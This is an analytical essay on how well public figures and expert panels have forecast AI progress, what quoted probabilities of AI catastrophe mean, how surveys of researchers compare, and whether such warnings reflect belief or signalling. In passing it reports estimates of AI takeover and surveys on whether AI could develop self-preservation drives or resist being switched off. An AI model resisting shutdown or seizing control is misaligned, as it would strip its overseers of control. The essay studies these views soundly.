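Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was due to come true between June and September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, he was almost certainly wrong, so Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) considers the more charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's. By then, articles were reporting that Amodei had said AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. The post's author thought the articles summarized him fairly but doubted that the claim was true.

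Anthropic's later figures support that doubt. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. That was eight months after the latest date forecast for 90% and two months after the date forecast for essentially all code. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but the company would presumably have reported 90% if Claude had reached it.

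Still, Amodei was right about the direction. Anthropic says that Claude's share of its code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change at the company would have been off by more than 75 percentage points. These are the company's own numbers, and they measure the share of code rather than the share of programmers' work. Amodei had said that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

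The same evening, he gave a rare numerical probability, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. The deadline for that forecast is March 2029, and people may well disagree then about whether it came true.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade, but hardly any forecast for the next three to six months could fail with an extra year or two to come true.

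### Musk, the sceptics and a cautious model

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in an April 2024 interview that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". By April 2026, the later deadline, AI systems beat nearly everyone at some tasks but failed at others that most people find easy, so he was wrong on any ordinary reading of his prediction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted at the start of 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive that year. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and on that definition he was right. This is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who makes the same prediction every year will be right until AGI arrives. A correct crash forecast from someone who predicts a crash every year is equally weak evidence. Marcus also proposed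 a harder test in 2022, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would still fail at least three of five tasks in 2029, including following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't take the bet.

Yann LeCun's best-known checkable claim did badly. On a January 2022 podcast, he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within two years chatbots were answering such questions correctly, though developers could have trained them on his example, which was famous by then. His broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, can't be scored because it has no date.

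One or two forecasts each are far too few to rank these men, but they show that a famous forecaster can be wrong in either direction, even a cautious one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra hedged carefully and stated her assumptions in a 2020 report that many people in the field used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective quoted in a comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, the blogger Scott Alexander credits her with roughly foreseeing how much companies would spend on computing and how far its price would fall. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Alexander says the error was large enough to ruin the estimate, although Cotra had said this was the number she was least sure of.

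The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Treated as certainties, the 69 forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.33 even if every partial hit counted as a success, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Readers probably shouldn't treat them as certainties, since predictions in such a list have to be interesting.

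### Less visible panels

Anonymous or little-known forecasters have made large errors of their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in the subjects covered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

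| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters did much worse than experts here, even though the institute had invited them for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than most people expected, so someone with the right general view of AI would have done well on all of them. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

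These forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not simply assuming that nothing changes. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. As in Tetlock's study, individuals failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

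The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel seems to be making a similar mistake about AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters later raised their expectations of AI's impact, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, so the two groups drew somewhat closer.

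Crowds can forecast AI reasonably well. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, analysed its record on AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster would get about the same score by saying 70% each time and being right seven times out of ten. Nobody knows how Musk or Amodei would have scored on the same questions.

Respondents to a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, forecast some of the same things as *AI 2027*, which allows a more direct comparison. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027* missed its own, earlier target by more, 10.5 points. Its revenue forecast was better, only slightly too low for the leading company, whereas the respondents' forecast for the leading companies combined was about half the true figure. The famous forecasters were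 therefore not clearly less accurate than the less famous respondents, although the survey tends to attract people who already take the *AI 2027* view of the world seriously and so are not typical of the public.

### From a record on technology to a forecast of doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone else to spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and he thinks it almost certainly will. Nobody can check that forecast yet. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) tried to use Yudkowsky's record on other questions to judge how much weight the forecast deserves.

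Garfinkel regards two of Yudkowsky's old predictions as fairly clear failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could improve its own code, with little computing power and little warning to the rest of the world. Progress has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to Hanson's position. Hanson also erred in that debate by praising a project that now looks like a dead end.

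The remaining examples are weaker evidence. Garfinkel argues, for instance, that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the case for it still had important gaps. This counts against Yudkowsky only for readers who already agree with Garfinkel about the gaps, since anyone who finds the early arguments convincing would see the estimate as good foresight.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. The selection matters because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 40 predictions at 90% will miss about four of them, and a critic who lists only those four can make her look reckless. Garfinkel later agreed that he had given too little support for his main conclusion, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He still thought the record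 suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that a pioneer may be early partly because he is too confident and reached his view before the evidence justified it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed in his reply that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided big claims. He thought readers should correct for the overconfidence but still give Yudkowsky's ideas a lot of weight.

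Ngo illustrated this with the value of funding Yudkowsky's own research. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks his key claims are 90% likely to be right, and everyone else thinks they are 10% likely. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. That is only twice the 10% she would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about a grant.

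Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter far more than that. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50%. Ngo's argument works well for a researcher choosing which ideas to explore. But a television viewer wondering whether to believe a near-certain forecast of doom is closer to Shah's position, and Garfinkel's evidence of overconfidence is more useful to her.

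### What accuracy about progress can show

The 2022 tournament is a more systematic test of Garfinkel's approach, because the same people answered questions about both the next few years and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the participants were fairly similar in accuracy, 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and many of those questions were about subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture. A real link between judgment about AI and beliefs about AI risk could easily go undetected in such data. Older research doesn't settle the question either. Luke Muehlhauser, whose 2019 review niplav quotes, found that long-range forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and that researchers could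 seldom compare their forecasts with a simple baseline.

There is also a reason to expect the link to be loose. If we simplify by assuming that an AI catastrophe requires AGI, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then leads to catastrophe. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks AGI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe should put the overall chance at 4%. If she learns that she has badly underestimated progress and raises the 80% to 100%, the overall chance rises only to 5%. Someone who also starts at 80% but thinks AGI has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe would put the overall chance at 40%, even if the two agreed about every benchmark for the rest of the century.

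A forecaster's accuracy about AI progress matters much more when the predicted catastrophe is near. In one tournament, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If AGI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the experts' estimate implies a 0.45% risk by 2030, nine times the superforecasters' 0.05%. Faster progress might also raise the 5%, because it would leave less time to make the systems safe. But how much it rises depends on how hard AI is to control and how governments respond, and a record of predicting test scores or revenue is little evidence that a forecaster can predict either.

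## What the quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe mean, and how surveys compare

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him on X and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom). Shendruk (2026) calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

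### What the famous figures refer to

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* soon listed Hubinger's number with older figures from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and noted that "doom" is a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give the period that Hinton's estimate covers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun as the two ends of the scale. Hinton's higher figure comes from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of extinction.

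| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (September 2026) | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Hinton (usual figure) | 10–20% | Human extinction | Next three decades |
| Hinton (his own view, 2024) | Over 50% | "Existential threat" | Not given |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Musk (reported in 2026) | Up to 20% | Apparently extinction | Not given |
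| Yampolskiy (reported in 2025) | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Not given |
| LeCun (reported in 2025) | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | Not given |

Hubinger's figure and Hinton's usual one are the easiest to compare, because both men named extinction and a period. If the risk behind Hinton's figure is the same in each of the three decades, it comes to between 3% and 7% per decade, so Hubinger is more worried. But Hinton may think that most of the danger comes early. In September 2026 the BBC asked him about a 10% chance within a decade, and he replied, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

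Amodei's 25% can't be compared with either figure because it is his probability that things go "really, really badly". That could mean a dictator using AI to seize power or terrorists using it to start a pandemic, and most people might survive both. He could put extinction at 2% or 20% without contradicting himself. By contrast, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

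A person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe can more than double depending on which outcome counts as a catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. A journalist could truthfully quote either number as his p(doom). The ten years start when powerful AI is built, so neither number is a forecast for a particular calendar year.

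In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Buck puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly accepts Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time, counting deaths over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. His takeover figure looks much higher than Hubinger's "over 10%", but his extinction figure is slightly lower.

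Retellings can also change a forecast's time frame. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) summarizes this as "this decade", and Shendruk changes it to "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years is about 4% over the four years to 2030. The mistake probably comes from Coxon's post, which said that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no probability.

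Hinton once overstated the confidence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, by attributing a figure of 99.999% to him. The response on Yudkowsky's website is that this would be "an insane degree of confidence". Shendruk lists Yudkowsky at over 95%, which leaves humanity up to a one-in-20 chance of survival, compared with one in 100,000 at 99.999%.

Soares and Yudkowsky's site also objects to quoting a single number because it hides what the forecaster assumes about how people will respond. Someone who says 80% may think that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, or that governments could easily prevent it but won't. The first opinion might lead a reader to give up, and the second might lead her to write to her representative. The site suggests asking for several probabilities, each assuming a different response.

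### Hinton's two figures

In the 2024 interview in which he gave a risk of more than 50%, Hinton explained that he usually says 10–20% because he takes into account the opinions of other people he knows, who think the risk is lower.

The higher figure is his estimate from the arguments alone. The lower one allows for the chance that his colleagues have seen something he has missed. For example, if he gave a quarter of the weight to his own 50% and three quarters to colleagues who say 5%, he would get about 16%. He can sincerely give both figures, but somebody deciding how to act would normally use the lower one.

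How Hinton compares with other experts depends heavily on which of his estimates is used. The 10–20% figure, which he reached partly by moving towards what other people think, makes him look like a moderate. His own reading of the arguments puts him well outside the mainstream.

The same ambiguity affects surveys, which seldom specify whether respondents should report their own reading of the arguments or adjust it for what others believe. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, ten find the arguments for catastrophe persuasive enough to say 50% and the other 90 say 5%. If they all report their own reading, the median is 5%. If they all defer completely to the group's average, everyone says 9.5%, and the median nearly doubles although nobody has changed their mind about the arguments.

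### What AI researchers say when asked

Shendruk argues that combining experts' guesses turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. She may be right about the actual risk, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from. But comparing famous people's guesses with other people's can still show whether their opinions are unusual.

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts. Its latest results came out in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

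The median answer of 10% is sensitive to a few responses. AI Impacts asked the question in three slightly different ways, and across all three, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if a few of them had said 5% instead, the median could have dropped to 5%.

That also helps to explain an apparent jump in concern. The median answer to the general question doubled in about a year, from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

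The earlier rounds suggest that opinion has been fairly stable. In 2022, 48% of 738 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

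In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. Readers therefore can't infer much from a p(doom) of 5% or 10% about whether someone is broadly for or against the technology.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

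The response rate was 10%, so the results could greatly exaggerate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly discusses the 2023 round, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, which should attract people without strong views. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

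Large numbers of activists taking the survey can't explain the result. The best check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had a median p(doom) of 5%, the same as the whole group.

This check can't detect people who skip the survey because they think the questions are silly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

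A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might skip the survey because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If the poll is right and all of these people would have given a probability near zero, including them would lower the share of researchers giving 10% or more in the latest round from 51% to 46%. That small change would take the median below 10%.

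Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. In 2023, women replied at about two thirds of the general rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of risk. The latest survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. Hubinger's post might suggest that including more of them would raise the figures, but he is a safety specialist, unlike most of the industry's engineers.

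### How the question changes the answer

AI researchers give very different answers to questions that seem almost the same. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date for automating every occupation was 2098, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Answers about extinction seem more consistent. In 2023, AI Impacts asked four versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

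All four, however, suggested extinction to the respondent. Researchers at University College London instead asked open questions, which let people name their own worries. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, reports the result, but its title overstates it. As the post says, someone can think catastrophic risk deserves study and still rank it well below misinformation. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction is 10% likely might well mention only misinformation.

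The 3% and AI Impacts' median of 10% may therefore both be right, since one measures how many people raise the subject unprompted and the other how likely they think it is once somebody else has raised it. The London survey also has a serious response problem. AI Impacts says that it had about 50% more respondents than the 2,778 of 2023 but that only 4% of the people invited took part, and that its authors apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. (AI Impacts was defending its own survey when it made this comparison.)

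A looser definition of catastrophe produces high probabilities for much nearer dates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. NDTV's article on the fear of extinction puts this study's 10% right after Hinton's, so a hurried reader could easily think the two estimates agree.

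### Safety specialists and superforecasters

People who work on AI risk give higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

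Most of the attendees had presumably chosen their work because they thought the risk was high. A critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos to read in advance. The post's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. The attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not even be bad.

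The audience at the Harvard event was even more clearly self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before hearing the speakers, about three times the mean among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023.

Superforecasters are at the low end. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with about 3% for the AI experts. According to a comment under the summit survey, estimates from the two groups combined ranged from roughly one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who said exactly zero.

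The superforecasters' low figure deserves some weight because of their earlier accuracy, but they badly underestimated AI progress in the same tournament. Their figure also covers only extinction, whereas the summit's 25% includes disempowerment, so the two groups disagree less than the 66-fold difference between their medians suggests.

Field looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that its owners can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

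Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

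Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the same person can be both concerned and sceptical.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety ideas. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field thinks better explanations would help. But people who find the risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism may be why they know less. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

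### Are the famous figures more extreme than the field?

The answer depends on which group counts as the field:

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

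Famous people tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. Four of the six people in the first table gave figures between 10% and 25%, using Hinton's usual figure. Yampolskiy is far above that range and LeCun far below it, so five of the six are at or above the researchers' median. Most of them are not outliers, though, since 26% of the researchers gave 25% or more. Six people picked at random from the survey would include at least five at 10% or more about one time in eight, so this count alone is weak evidence that famous people give higher estimates.

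The gap is larger when the forecasts are for the same outcome. Hinton and Hubinger gave their figures for extinction, while the researchers' 10% also covers disempowerment. The tournament's AI experts considered extinction alone, and Hinton's 10–20% is three to seven times their median, even though his forecast covers a period less than half as long. His figure is about 26 to 53 times the superforecasters' median. Those medians are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so some of the experts would probably give higher figures now.

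Among safety specialists, the same figures look ordinary or even low. Hubinger's "over 10%" might not stand out at the summit, although it is hard to be sure because his estimate covers a short period. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older forum post, a reader who had collected public estimates in a database wrote that the answers in an anonymous survey seemed notably higher than several estimates published under their authors' names, including one by the philosopher Toby Ord. He warned that most of the estimates were not directly comparable.

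Yampolskiy's 99% would stand out even among safety specialists, since it is higher than any of the 59 answers from the summit. LeCun's near-zero estimate is less unusual: seven tournament participants said exactly zero, and others came very close.

The press lists and websites are not representative samples of famous people. The quotations on Soares and Yudkowsky's site all come from signatories of a public statement on extinction risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes twelve interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who puts the probability of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda, who says it is at least 10%. Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed the interviews, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with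 something to say were the most likely to agree to take part.

Sceptics are also less likely to give a probability that can be quoted. Snoswell and colleagues asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no, which is hard to convert into a percentage. Dietterich refused to answer the survey. If people who think the risk is negligible often decline to estimate it, the published estimates will be higher than those of experts as a whole, even if everyone who gives one is sincere.

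## Whether the quoted AI probabilities express belief, signalling or both

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he expected people to question his motives. He insisted that the people building AI were sincerely afraid of it, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Many people were unconvinced. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

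A speaker can be signalling without lying. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 10% may mention it to investors because it makes her company sound important, or wait to state it until politicians are paying attention. Evidence that she had such a motive therefore doesn't show that she disbelieves the number, so her sincerity and her motives have to be judged separately.

### What the speakers might gain

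A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies to customers and investors that AI is very powerful. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that such warnings help to sell the technology, "intentional or not". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks companies that need so much capital have to be selling something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He notes that Musk and others gave similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment.

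That sequence is weak evidence, since investors had many other reasons to put money into AI as it improved. Serazio has also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, so companies seem to prefer promises to threats in their advertising.

The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, writing in Big Technology, rejects the claim that the warnings are marketing. He argues that they could lead to hearings and pauses in data-centre construction just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. If this is marketing, he writes, it is "a massive failure". But companies sometimes run marketing campaigns that fail, and warnings that alarm voters may still excite investors. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* reported in September that Anthropic might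 be worth $2 trillion when it went public. The valuation was about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from December. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for the shares without the warnings.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the most popular accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* takes the idea from the economist George Stigler. Complying with a rule can cost a small firm about as much as a large one. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $40 million.

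One of the article's examples is Philip Morris, which lobbied for a law that banned free cigarette samples, billboards and branded merchandise, all of which a new rival might have used to attract smokers. But cigarettes do kill people, so an industry can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger.

The companies' conduct only partly fits the capture story. According to the personal site jeanne-s, OpenAI lobbied the governor of California to veto SB 1047, a bill that called for outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols, and he did. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, and it has since asked for audits and incident reporting itself. Its opposition to the bill suggests that it didn't simply want heavy regulation, but is consistent with wanting to choose its own regulation.

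Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September. He said the companies were proposing to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from his old agency. By the end of November Amodei had gone further. According to Hot Air, his second essay on pacing AI proposed letting the government block both the training and the release of a model. Hot Air thinks the outside evaluators would be Anthropic's friends and beneficiaries. That is a good reason to examine who the evaluators are, but a rule that could stop Anthropic from training its own models would be a risky way to protect its profits.

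Other alleged motives apply to individuals. In a company where most people worry about extinction, giving a high estimate carries no social penalty and may help a person fit in. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that doomsday arguments help the labs "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right, agreement among the staff partly reflects whom the labs attract.

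In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Having taken a position in public, they also feel obliged to stay consistent with it. Such people may believe every number they state, because the rewards have changed their beliefs.

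Critics of AI companies can also make careers out of their criticism. Kantrowitz mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Some people also want to persuade the public to act. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, says in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* that "it's on me and the rest of the field to be direct".

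Coxon seems to have planned his announcement to some degree. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sets out Sacks's case, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Professional advocates shared his posts within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that he wanted to be heard, which someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also want.

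These motives would affect a stated probability in different ways. A company that wants customers would like the danger to sound large but manageable. A critic who needs attention gains by giving a higher probability than other critics. Someone who wants Congress to act might raise her figure to frighten people, or lower it for fear that nobody will listen to a person who says 80%.

Ng, who lists most of the commercial motives, warns against using them to judge individuals. He says it is hard to guess why any particular person acts as they do, and he prefers to argue about a policy's merits. He also declares his own interest in open-source AI. Other sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Sacks made his career investing in technology.

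### Pressure to sound calm

Coxon thinks the publicly quoted probabilities are more likely to be too low than too high. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he has heard the same people express fear. This would be herding in the sense used in the forecasting models.

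Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation, describes the same pressure in *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, The Straits Times' reprint of a *New York Times* report. He says people kept quiet for a long time because they were scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure. He considers this a key fact against the claim that the warnings are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread such warnings would let its staff give them.

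Mowshowitz's argument is partly convincing, but a company might want its chief executive to give a careful warning and still fear what 1,000 employees would say. The pressure also can't be very strong, since Evan Hubinger posted his "over 10%" without leaving Anthropic. His colleague Samuel Marks then wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Fortune (2026) reported.

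Coxon's testimony covers less than it first appears to. According to TechSpot, he worked at OpenAI for three years and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, so he had about two months to hear what its executives say in private. He also didn't find the same fear everywhere. In Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, he says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A fearful remark over lunch also doesn't give a probability, so an executive who says "25%" to a journalist and "I'm terrified" to a colleague may mean the same thing both times.

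If Coxon is right, however, some readers have been correcting these figures in the wrong direction. Suppose an executive believes the probability is 30% but says 20% to sound sensible. A reader who suspects the figure is inflated for marketing and halves it to 10% ends up with a third of what the executive believes.

### What company leaders said before they had companies

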